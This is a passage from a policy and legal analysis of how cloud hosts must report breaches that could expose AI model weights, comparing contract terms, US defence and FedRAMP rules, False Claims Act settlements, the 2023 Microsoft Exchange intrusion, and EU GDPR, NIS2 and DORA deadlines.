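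Insider theft also complicates notification, because the people who should report it may work for the thief. The developer therefore needs evidence that doesn't pass through the host's management. If the developer runs its own key server, it can see every request to decrypt the weights. The host could also send its egress records to the developer automatically every day.

The standard terms offer some protection against a host that is also a competitor. AWS promises not to use a customer's content to compete with the customer's products. A developer could sue if AWS broke that promise, but it would first have to discover that AWS had done so.

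### Who can insist on better terms

Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A host that has invested in a developer has an unusually good reason to protect the developer's weights, because a theft could reduce the value of its stake. It also talks to the developer constantly, so its engineers may report a breach long before its lawyers have checked what notice the contract requires.

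But a host that has invested in the developer may also have a reason to keep quiet about a theft, since the news could lower the value of its stake. And a developer that depends on one company for both money and computing will hesitate to sue it. These relationships probably help prevent breaches but make contracts harder to enforce. A developer whose host is also an investor should therefore care more about automatic evidence and fixed deadlines, which work without a lawsuit, than about the size of the liability cap.

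A frontier developer has some bargaining power over its cloud host, because the host would lose a great deal of revenue if the developer left. But the threat to leave is credible only if another host has enough chips available. AWS's standard terms let it end the relationship with 30 days' notice, and a large developer could struggle to move everything in that time. Using several hosts makes it easier to leave any one of them, but it also puts the weights in more places.

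Hosts have a reasonable case for refusing to pay the full value of a stolen model. Suppose a model cost $78 million to train and has a one in a thousand chance of being stolen from a host in any year. The expected loss is $78,000 a year, and the host may be charging $300 to store the file. To cover that loss, the host would have to become an insurer and raise its price, and it would have trouble estimating the risk because so few thefts are publicly known.

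This argument is much weaker against a duty to give notice. Telling a developer that someone has entered its storage takes the host very little effort, and the host has to find out whose storage it was anyway. Google already promises notice for all customer data in its standard terms, so a developer negotiating with AWS can ask why AWS should promise less for weights. A fixed deadline in hours is harder to obtain, because a host with thousands of customers would rather follow one procedure for all of them. It could still agree to a short deadline for the few customers whose files are worth tens of millions of dollars.

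A small developer can't expect a cloud company to rewrite its contract, but the developer can compare published terms before choosing a host and encrypt its stored weights under a key it keeps elsewhere.

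## The US government as customer: defence contracts, FedRAMP and the 2023 Microsoft breach

The US government is one of the few customers that can make a cloud company accept its terms. A company that handles sensitive information for the Pentagon must report a breach within 72 hours, and new federal rules give some cloud providers as little as 15 minutes. The government can also recover money from suppliers that knowingly bill it without meeting its security terms. But these rules mostly protect the government's own information, so they only sometimes help a developer whose weights are on the same machines.

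### What the Pentagon's clause requires after a breach

Military contracts deal with breaches in a clause that contractors call by its number, DFARS 252.204-7012. DFARS is the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), a memo that replaces part of those rules until a formal revision, contains a version of the clause dated June 2026. (The Department of War is the current name of the Defense Department.)

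The clause protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that must be safeguarded under law or government policy. The Pentagon must also have supplied it, or the contractor must have produced, received or stored it while doing the work. Typical examples are engineering drawings and source code with a military use.

The trigger is a "cyber incident", meaning an action through a computer network that compromises information or could harm a system. A compromise includes cases in which copying "may have occurred", so a contractor can't wait for proof that the intruder took anything. But because the definition refers to networks, a contractor could argue that no cyber incident took place if an engineer copied files directly from a machine to a portable drive.

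Once it discovers an incident, the contractor must find out which computers, data and user accounts the intruder compromised, and check other machines on its network that the intruder may have reached. It must report the incident to the Pentagon through a website within 72 hours of discovering it. Reporting requires an approved digital certificate, so a host without one could spend part of the 72 hours applying for it. If the contractor isolates malicious software, it must send a copy to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, not to the official who manages the contract.

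#### Keeping the evidence

For at least 90 days after reporting a breach, the contractor must keep the relevant records of network traffic and an image (a complete copy of the storage) of every affected system it knows about. This gives the Pentagon time to request the images or decline them.

A rule like this would have helped after the second Fireworks breach. Notion deleted its files from Fireworks before anyone had established which chats the intruders had taken. If Fireworks had made images in October, when it discovered the intrusion, investigators could have examined those instead.

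Storing images costs little compared with what a model is worth. Suppose an intruder reached 100 machines that hold ten terabytes each. The images would fill a million gigabytes, and storing them for three months at 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month would cost $75,000. Copying ten terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes nearly three hours, so a host that wants to restore service sooner needs spare machines.

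An image of a machine that holds model weights also contains the weights, so a host that preserves images as evidence creates another copy that could be stolen. The host should encrypt the images and keep them off any network the intruder entered. The Pentagon's clause doesn't include these precautions, but a hosting contract should.

#### Government access

If the Pentagon asks, the contractor must give it access to any further information or equipment needed for a forensic investigation. If the Pentagon decides to assess the damage, the contractor must also hand over the material it preserved. The clause sets no deadline for either.

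Investigators may learn a lot about a contractor's business this way. The Pentagon must guard against unauthorised release of the contractor's trade secrets, which the contractor is supposed to mark where it can. But the Pentagon may share information with organisations the breach could affect, law enforcement, and outside firms that help it investigate. If one of those outside firms misuses the information, the company that reported the breach can sue that firm. These rules are more practical than AWS's confidentiality clause, which could leave a developer unsure whether it may warn its other hosts.

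Contractors would have a reason not to report incidents if every report counted against them. Under *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the codified instructions for officials who use the clause, a report is not by itself evidence that a contractor's security was inadequate. A developer could offer its host the same assurance.

Like the IPO's model contract, the Pentagon's clause sets no deadline for shutting the intruder out, so a contractor could comply with it while the intruder was still copying files.

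### Subcontractors and outside cloud providers

The prime contractor, the company that signs with the Pentagon, must put the clause into every subcontract that involves covered defence information, and may change only the names of the parties. This flow-down requirement applies even when the subcontractor sells an ordinary commercial service.

Subcontractors report breaches directly to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon should hear within three days of a sub-host discovering one, however many companies are between them.

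The companies between the subcontractor and the Pentagon learn much less. A subcontractor only has to give the next company up, "as soon as practicable", the number that the Pentagon assigns to its report. A developer that worked for the Pentagon and rented machines from a subcontractor would know that there had been an incident, but the clause wouldn't entitle it to any details. A private contract could copy the direct reporting and also require the sub-host to send the same report to every company above it.

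Under a separate rule in the clause, a contractor that stores covered information with an outside cloud provider must "require and ensure" that the provider meets FedRAMP Moderate, a federal security standard, or an equivalent. The contractor must also ensure that the provider complies with the clause's terms on reporting, malicious software, images, forensic access and damage assessment. Cloud terms that promise notice only of personal data breaches, like AWS's European addendum, wouldn't be enough.

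But the list of terms for cloud providers leaves out the paragraph on subcontracts. A provider that rents machines from another company may therefore have no express duty under this rule to impose the same terms on that company. The second Fireworks breach came through a supplier in this position. The contractor still has to ensure that its provider can comply, and would be wise to ask whose machines the provider uses and what their owner has promised.

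### FedRAMP's reporting times

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, approves cloud services for use by federal agencies. In June 2026 it published *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, a new set of rules for reporting breaches. Cloud providers can adopt the rules now and must follow them from 1 January 2027. Grace periods last until June 2027 for some providers and until the next independent assessment for others.

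A provider must "promptly" decide whether an incident has affected, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data. If so, the provider should rate the likely effect on government agencies from 1 (minimal) to 5 (debilitating for more than one agency). The deadline for the first report depends on this rating and the provider's certification class.

| Certification class | Ratings 3 to 5 | Rating 2 | Rating 1 |
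|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day |
| C | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 business day |
| D | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |

Class A has the same times as Class B, but as a recommendation.

A provider that doesn't rate an incident promptly must treat it as a 5, which removes the advantage of delaying the rating. This default is worth copying in hosting contracts, which could require the host to treat every breach as having reached the weights until it can show otherwise.

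Even these limits look less strict compared with the time a thief needs to copy the weights. At one gigabit a second, an intruder can copy about a ninth of a one-terabyte file in 15 minutes, nearly half in an hour, and the whole file twice in six hours. The intruder will also have had some time before the reporting period began. A report within 15 minutes could still allow a developer to refuse further requests for its decryption key or ask the host to disconnect a machine, but after six hours either step would probably be too late to prevent the theft.

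Fifteen minutes is too short to investigate a breach and write a careful report, so FedRAMP asks only for what the provider knows at the time, including a description, a timeline and a list of agencies that are probably affected. The provider then sends updates on signs of intrusion and the cause, with a limit of three hours for a serious Class D incident. FedRAMP also recommends automating these reports instead of writing emails by hand.

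Providers that haven't switched to the new rule must still follow the older, simpler one, which FedRAMP says requires them to report a suspected or confirmed incident within one hour of identifying it. The older rule covers any possible loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability affecting the service's assets, whereas the new rule covers only federal customers' data. The older rule might therefore apply to a private customer's weights.

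The new 15-minute period may also start later, because FedRAMP's diagram shows it starting after the provider has decided that the incident is reportable. A provider that took a day to decide could still meet the limit, and an agency would have to argue that a day was not "prompt". A fixed time limit for that decision would close this gap.

A provider that lacks proper reporting procedures must draw up a plan to fix this and has three months to do so. If it fails, FedRAMP may revoke its certification. Losing federal customers would badly hurt a large cloud company, but the threat matters little to an inference company with no federal customers.

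### False Claims Act settlements

The government can enforce contractors' security promises through the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Billing for work while knowingly ignoring the contract's security terms can count as a false claim.

The defence contractor MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million in a settlement that directly concerned a customer's responsibility for its host. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP admitted that from January 2018 to September 2022 it had used an outside company to host its email without ensuring that the company met the FedRAMP Moderate standard and the Pentagon's requirements for reporting incidents. The case was about what MORSECORP had billed for, so the government didn't need to show that an intruder had read the emails.

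A developer that sells its model to the Pentagon and runs it on a third party's servers could be in the same position. It may have to pay even without a breach if its host never promised to report one. It therefore has a strong reason to get that promise in writing before it first bills the Pentagon.

A whistleblower brought the MORSECORP case and received 18.5 per cent of the settlement, or $851,000, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Rewards this large encourage insiders to report problems, and could be especially useful when a host's managers want to hide them.

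At least two more companies settled in 2026. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over allegations that one of its units had failed to meet a defence contract's cybersecurity requirements, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*. LOGZONE, which supplies logistics services to the Navy, agreed to pay $507,144. It had given its own security a perfect score of 110, but government auditors later gave it a negative score, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026).

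The Pentagon nevertheless decided in July 2026 to rely more on contractors' self-assessments. According to the Department of War memo, it suspended the next phase of its certification programme, due in November, and told officials to remove the programme's requirements from existing contracts. Officials may still ask for self-assessments. After LOGZONE, a developer has some reason to ask whether a host's score came from the host itself or from an outside assessor.

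Liability can also pass to a new owner. In another settlement, a company that had bought a contractor's cybersecurity business became its "successor in liability", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Anyone buying a host that serves the government should check the promises it has made to the government as well as its current security.

These settlements have limits as a deterrent. MORSECORP's $4.6 million was about 6 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The money goes to the government and any whistleblower. A developer that rents machines for purely private work can't use the Act against its host, so it needs its own remedy, such as liquidated damages.

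### The 2023 breach of Microsoft Exchange Online

In May and June 2023, intruders read mailboxes on Exchange Online, the email service that Microsoft runs for other organisations. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major breaches. The board attributed the intrusion to Storm-0558, a group with ties to the Chinese government.

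The intruders entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

#### Who noticed, and which log they used

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June, when its security staff saw unusual access to its email. The next day, an alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. Staff had written the alert themselves, using a log called MailItemsAccessed that records when somebody opens items in a mailbox. The alert had produced false alarms before, but they investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

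Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid for a premium service, as the State Department had. A customer on a cheaper plan could have had equally good security staff and still missed the intrusion without the log. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum set of logs by default, at no extra charge. Microsoft has since extended the log to customers with standard licences.

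A notification deadline that starts when the host discovers a breach could not have produced an earlier warning from Microsoft, because Microsoft didn't know about the breach until its customer called. Customers need the logs so that they can look for breaches themselves, and the deadline should also start when a customer reports suspicious activity.

A developer is well placed to write its own alerts because it knows when its weights should move, such as when a machine starts up or a new version arrives. If the host sends it a record of every read of the weights file, the developer can investigate reads that happen at any other time. The host might mistake those reads for normal use of a customer's file.

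#### The stolen signing key

The intruders had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Exchange Online admitted anyone who presented a digital pass, called a token, with a valid signature, and the key let the intruders sign their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too. The intruders could therefore get into practically any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

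Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. No automatic system warned staff that an old key was still active. A contract that requires a host to replace keys after a breach should also set a maximum key age, because replacing this key on schedule would have made the stolen copy useless.

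Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had used ordinary stolen passwords or a compromised device, and didn't discover until 26 June that they were forging tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, but doesn't explain why this came before the discovery. By 27 June Microsoft had also cleared stored data from its systems so that tokens made with the key would stop working. Containment took 11 days from the State Department's call. In that time, an intruder could have copied a one-terabyte weights file over a connection of 10 megabits a second.

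Other victims depended on Microsoft to tell them about the breach, because only Microsoft could identify most of them. It notified the Commerce Department on 23 June, a week after the State Department's call, and began notifying individuals around 4 July. An immediate warning to all government customers might have led some of those that had bought the necessary logs to check them sooner.

#### What Microsoft still did not know

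Microsoft examined 46 theories of how the intruders had obtained the key, but nine months later it still didn't know. It also couldn't be sure when the breach began. It had given the start as 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days, so when the State Department called, they would normally have gone back only to 17 May, and evidence of earlier activity might have been lost.

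The Pentagon's 90-day rule has the same weakness. It requires a contractor to preserve the logs it still has when it discovers an incident, but any it deleted the month before are lost. A hosting contract therefore needs to set a minimum period for keeping logs, whether or not an incident has been discovered. For records of access to weights, a year or more seems reasonable, since the logs take up little space and a thief may stay hidden for months.

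Microsoft was also slow to correct its public account. On 6 September 2023 it published a blog post saying that the intruders had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the board so in November but didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, more than six months after publishing it. By comparison, Fireworks took a month to correct its first bulletin.

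Customers who believed the mistaken post would have thought the cause was known and the problem fixed, even though nobody could rule out that the intruders had taken other keys. A contract can require a host to correct a material error within a few days of finding it and to send the correction to everyone who received the original.

Microsoft published the correction only after repeated questions from the board, which called the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Even while the board existed, a private customer could not question Microsoft this way. A customer would need contractual rights to receive a written explanation of the cause and to interview the people who investigated it.

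### Whether these rules protect model weights

The rules for federal suppliers are stricter than most commercial terms, but a developer can rely on them only if their triggers cover its weights.

| Part of the duty | Pentagon's clause | FedRAMP's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cyber incident affecting covered defence information or a system that handles it | Incident affecting, or likely to affect, federal customers' data |
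| Clock start | Discovery | Provider's decision that the incident is reportable |
| Time limit | 72 hours | 15 minutes to 1 business day |
| Required act | Investigate, report, preserve evidence | Report, send updates, send a final report |
| Recipient | The Pentagon | FedRAMP, agency customers and other affected parties |
| Proof | System images and traffic records; forensic access | Timeline, signs of intrusion, cause |
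| Remedy | Possible False Claims Act liability | Correction plan; possible loss of certification |

The Pentagon's reporting trigger is more useful to a developer because it covers systems as well as information. If military staff send covered information to a model in their prompts and an intruder breaks into the server that runs it, the host has to report the incident even if the intruder copied only the weights. For weights kept in separate storage with no defence information, the clause would apply only if the weights themselves were covered defence information. A model trained on controlled weapons data might well qualify, but a general model that the developer sells to everyone probably wouldn't. The codified instructions also exempt contracts that are solely for off-the-shelf products.

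FedRAMP's new rules are less likely to help. A private developer's weights are not federal customers' data, so the host wouldn't have to report a theft from storage that holds only those weights. Neither set of rules gives the developer a clear right to be told that its weights were stolen.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and to put them into contracts. The June 2026 version of the Pentagon's breach clause doesn't mention AI or model weights, so any such requirements would have to come from another clause. Any such clause should treat the weights as protected information wherever the host stores them.

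In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that explicitly covered model weights. It would have restricted exports of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, and set security conditions for companies that host them. The department withdrew the rule that May, shortly before most companies had to comply. An export rule could have covered only part of the problem, because intruders can steal weights from data centres in the United States as well as abroad.

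A broader law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), requires companies in critical industries to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties apply only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024. Before relying on it, a developer should check whether a final version is in force and covers its host. The reports go to the government, so a developer would still need a contract that requires the host to notify it.

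## European rules for cloud hosts: GDPR, NIS2 and DORA

A single break-in at a cloud company in the European Union can fall under three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity, covers companies that provide important services, including cloud computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms, along with the technology they rent. None of these laws mentions model weights. A host may therefore have to report the theft of a developer's weights to a government within 24 hours without having to tell the developer.

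### The GDPR: from host to customer to regulator

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A host is normally the processor and its customer the controller. Under Article 33, the host must tell its customer about a personal data breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. Once the customer is aware of the breach, it has 72 hours to tell the national data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the customer takes longer, it must explain why.

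Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that unauthorised access is enough to make an incident a personal data breach, so neither the host nor its customer can wait for proof that data was copied. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the customer must warn them too.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities issue joint guidance, treats a customer as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The customer can investigate briefly first. In one of the board's examples, a man tells a company that he has received an email impersonating it, with accurate details of how he uses its service. The company's 72 hours begin only once it has investigated and found an intruder in its network and evidence of access to personal data.

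The board expects companies to finish these first checks soon after the first alert, except in unusual cases. JD Supra quotes the board's guidance that a notification "does not need to be postponed" until the company has fully assessed the risk and impact, and concludes that investigating probably won't give a company more time to report.

When the host finds the breach, the board generally treats the customer as aware of it once the host has told the customer. The board recommends that the host notify the customer promptly and send details later, but it doesn't specify a number of hours. Fireworks took nine days to tell Notion about its second breach. If the GDPR applied to that data, Fireworks would have to defend the nine days as reasonable, but Notion's 72 hours would have started only when Fireworks told it.

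A host that passes personal data to a sub-host must impose the same data protection duties on it by contract, and it remains liable to its customer if the sub-host fails to meet them. This flow-down rule is legally binding, but it does not define how long each company in the chain may delay reporting a breach.

A host that breaks its duty to give notice can face a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People harmed by the violation can also claim compensation. These rules don't help a developer whose weights were stored without any personal data alongside them, unless the weights themselves count as personal data. The EDPB wrote in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that authorities should judge each case, so a developer could argue that its weights are personal data but might not succeed.

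#### Whether 72 hours has become 96

The European Commission has proposed giving customers 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach to the authority, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Customers would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. Both changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules.

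The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, backed both changes on 21 October 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). But it can't begin negotiating with the Parliament until the Parliament agrees its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The Parliament had not done so a week after the Council's decision (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*), and Lewis Silkin still described the changes as proposals on 10 November. The limit therefore remains 72 hours. News that the Omnibus has passed refers to its AI-related part, which the EU adopted on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

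The extra day would go to the customer. Nothing in these accounts of the proposal would make a host tell its customer any sooner.

### NIS2: the host reports to the government

NIS2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), puts a reporting duty on the host itself. Each member state must write the directive into its own law, so the authority that receives the report differs by country.

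NIS2 covers cloud and data-centre providers of at least medium size (roughly 50 staff, or annual turnover and assets above €10 million). *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* defines cloud computing as on-demand, remote access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow and shrink. A company that rents out chips by the hour clearly fits this definition. An inference company like Fireworks probably does too, because the definition includes software that customers use over the internet. A company that houses other firms' servers counts as a data-centre provider, but a developer that runs a data centre only for its own models doesn't. American cloud companies that sell to European customers are also covered, and must appoint a representative in Europe if they have no base there.

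Under NIS2, a host must report a "significant incident", one that could severely disrupt its services, cost it money or do considerable damage to somebody else. The directive gave the Commission until 17 October 2024 to set more exact tests for cloud and data-centre providers (Springlex, 2022). One test it adopted covers any suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data in a cloud service, which seems to include the theft of a weights file. Another covers stolen trade secrets, but only the host's own, not a developer's.

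After a significant incident the host has three reports to make:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment of the damage and any signs of intrusion that others could look for
- a final report within one month of the notification

The host sends these reports to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a public body that helps organisations under attack, or to another authority chosen by the country. According to *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, the early warning needs only enough information to make the authority aware of the incident and let the host ask for help. Where relevant, the host also indicates whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the effects may cross borders. The preamble adds that reporting should not take staff away from handling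 the incident, which is sensible when a host has few experts and needs them to shut an intruder out.

The CSIRT or authority should reply to the host within 24 hours where possible, according to the article as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the host sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of handling the incident.

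The developer has a much weaker claim to notice than the government. Where appropriate, the host must tell customers about a significant incident that is likely to harm *the provision of its services*. Copying a file doesn't interrupt any service, so a host could argue that this duty doesn't apply when somebody steals weights. The host must also advise customers about a significant threat that may affect them. A developer could rely on this if the intruder seemed likely to return, but advice about a future attack is much less useful than notice of the theft.

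National authorities can fine cloud hosts for reporting late, and none of the money goes to the developer. For a large cloud company, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set similar deadlines. The government introduced it in November 2025, and it passed its second reading in the House of Commons in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would require cloud companies, larger data centres and firms that manage other companies' computers to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72. They would also have to warn customers likely to be harmed by the incident, which looks broad enough to include a developer whose weights were stolen. Much of the bill needs further regulations to take effect, so a developer should check whether it has become law and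 which duties are in force before relying on it.

### DORA: the bank reports, and its contracts bind the host

DORA, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025. It requires a financial firm to report a breach to its supervisor even if the breach happened at the firm's host. The firm can pay the host to file the report but remains responsible for the reporting.

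The firm has to report incidents that it classifies as "major". According to DORA Docs' *Incident classification*, an unofficial guide, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves successful malicious access that may lead to data loss or meets at least two other thresholds. Under the Commission's classification rules, available on Europalov, an intrusion can qualify before anyone knows its effects, so a bank can't put off reporting until it knows what the intruder took.

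The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for reporting major incidents. A firm must send its first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due 72 hours after the first notification, even if nothing has changed. The final report, which gives the incident's cause and costs, is due a month after the intermediate report or its latest update.

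A firm that hasn't classified an incident by DORA's 24-hour reporting deadline has four hours from classification to report it. A firm that took five days to classify an incident could therefore still file on time, though its supervisor might well ask about the delay. DORA would be stricter if it adopted FedRAMP's rule that a provider slow to rate an incident must assume the highest severity.

A small investment firm that classifies an incident on Saturday morning can generally wait until noon on Monday to report it, while a bank has four hours. The agents in the Hugging Face breach broke in on a Saturday, so a law about model weights should follow the rule for banks.

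#### What the bank must demand from its host

DORA affects hosts mainly through the contracts that financial firms are allowed to sign. Every contract for technology services must specify where the provider will keep the data and how the firm can get it back if the provider goes bankrupt or the contract ends. It must also oblige the provider to help with an incident, either free or at a price fixed beforehand.

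The terms are stricter when the service supports a critical or important function, such as payments. The provider must test its emergency plans and take part in the firm's security tests. The firm and its supervisor have unrestricted rights to inspect the provider and to copy relevant documents on site if those documents are critical to the provider's operations. Similar rights would give a developer considerably better access to the records of who read its weights than an annual audit report does.

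A firm must also be able to end the contract if the provider shows weaknesses in how it protects data, "whether personal or otherwise sensitive data, or non-personal data". That wording would cover the weights of a fraud-detection model a bank has trained. If the service is critical, the provider must keep it running for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere.

But DORA doesn't set a number of hours for the most urgent step, notifying the bank. The contract must include "notice periods and reporting obligations", and the parties choose the periods. A slow host doesn't make the bank miss its own four-hour deadline, because that time starts when the bank becomes aware, so the bank has less reason to insist on a very short notice period. DORA also sets no time limit for shutting an intruder out and no sum that the host must pay the bank if it fails.

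#### Subcontractors

The contract must state whether the host may subcontract a critical service and on what conditions. Before signing, the firm must consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the work. A Commission regulation in force since July 2025 also requires the host to monitor its subcontractors, extend inspection rights to cover them and warn the firm of important changes early enough for the firm to object.

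These rules apply to the service that the customer uses, so they leave out subcontractors that the host uses for other purposes. The provider behind the second Fireworks breach hosted development machines, so a bank using Fireworks' customer platform might have approved every subcontractor behind that platform without hearing of this one. For weights, the list of subcontractors should include any company whose machines hold a copy, whatever the machines are for.

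#### Direct supervision of critical providers

The three European authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets designate the technology providers that the financial system most depends on, considering how many important firms rely on each provider and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Several companies that host frontier models are therefore already under direct supervision because of their role in finance rather than AI.

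One of the authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each company. It can demand documents, including incident reports, and inspect the company's premises. An inspection outside the EU needs the company's consent, and the local authority must not object. The overseer also checks how promptly the company reports incidents to its financial customers.

A company that refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors can face a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €100 billion takes in about €274 million a day, so it could owe €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

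The penalty doesn't apply to ignoring the overseer's security recommendations. A company has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicly name it if its explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. A cloud company would probably fear that order more than the penalty, because other customers would notice.

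The seven parts of the main reporting duty look like this under each law:

| Part of the duty | GDPR | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Personal data breach | Significant incident | Major incident |
| Clock start | Host's awareness | Host's awareness | Bank's classification, with a limit from its awareness |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | 4 hours (24 from awareness), then 72 hours, then one month |
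| Required act | Host notifies | Host warns, notifies and sends a final report | Bank sends first, intermediate and final reports |
| Recipient | Customer | CSIRT or other authority | Financial supervisor |
| Proof | Facts for the customer's own record of the breach | First assessment, signs of intrusion, cause | Signs of intrusion, cause, costs |
| Remedy | Fines; compensation for people harmed | Fines | Penalties for the bank; the bank may leave the host |

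### An intruder at 09:00 on a Monday

Suppose a cloud host in the EU finds an intruder at 09:00 on a Monday. The intruder has reached storage where a bank keeps payment records, an online shop keeps its customers' names and addresses, and an AI developer keeps model weights. The host realises at once that the incident is significant, and at 15:00 it tells the bank and the shop. The bank classifies the incident as major at 18:00. Everyone then uses all the time the rules allow.

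| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Law | Due if the intruder reached only the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without undue delay (here 15:00 Monday) | Host | Bank and shop | GDPR; the bank's contract under DORA | No |
| 22:00 Monday | Bank | Financial supervisor | DORA | No |
| 09:00 Tuesday | Host | CSIRT or other authority | NIS2 | Yes |
| 09:00 Thursday | Host | CSIRT or other authority | NIS2 | Yes |
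| 15:00 Thursday | Bank and shop, separately | Data protection authority | GDPR | No |
| 22:00 Thursday | Bank | Financial supervisor | DORA | No |
| One month after the host's Thursday notification | Host | CSIRT or other authority | NIS2 | Yes |
| One month after the bank's intermediate report | Bank | Financial supervisor | DORA | No |
| Without undue delay | Bank | Clients whose financial interests suffer | DORA | No |
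| Without undue delay | Bank and shop | People at high risk | GDPR | No |

The bank also appears under the GDPR because payment records nearly always include personal data. Its first DORA deadline is the earlier of two limits, so it falls at 22:00 on Monday, four hours after classification, rather than at 15:00 on Tuesday, 24 hours after the bank heard from the host.

Eight of these reports have fixed deadlines. If the intruder reached only the weights, three of the eight still apply, and the host sends all three to the government. None of the rules in the table requires anyone to tell the developer. The EU AI Act may require the developer to report the theft as a serious incident, but the developer can do so only after learning of it.

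If the intruder could read everything but copied only the weights, all eight reports could be due, because the GDPR covers access without copying and DORA covers access that *may* lead to data loss. The bank and the shop would then have a right to be told about the break-in, but the developer, the only customer whose files were taken, would not. A host that wants to treat the case as "weights only" needs logs that show the intruder accessed nothing else.

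A host that is slow to notify its customers also delays most of the deadlines in the table. If it told the bank and the shop at 09:00 on Wednesday instead of 15:00 on Monday, their deadlines would all fall 42 hours later, and the financial supervisor's first report would be due at 16:00 on Wednesday. Only the NIS2 deadlines would stay the same, because they run from when the host itself becomes aware of the breach. In both cases, an intruder who began copying a one-terabyte weights file at 09:00 on Monday could have finished before the host told anyone.

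### DORA as a pattern for hosts of weights

Banks and other financial firms in the EU may not sign a cloud contract without the terms DORA requires. A bank can therefore get better breach terms than a small developer, even if it has no more bargaining power. A host that refuses the terms loses the whole industry's business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer financial customers special DORA terms, which suggests that they can accept such rules when the law requires them.

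Lawmakers could do the same for weights by allowing developers of the most capable models to use only hosts that accept a fixed list of contract terms. The legal duty would fall on the developer, as it does on the bank, and the host would be bound by its contract with the developer. If the list included a penalty clause, even a large developer would benefit, because it wouldn't have to demand the clause from a host that was also its investor.

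Some of DORA's terms would need only small changes. DORA requires certain financial firms to hire testers to attack their live systems at least every three years, and their providers must take part. Developers could have testers try to copy out a dummy file as large as the real weights, without warning the host's security staff. The test would measure how long the host takes to notice, and developers could use that time to set a containment deadline instead of guessing. DORA's transition period would be valuable without changes.

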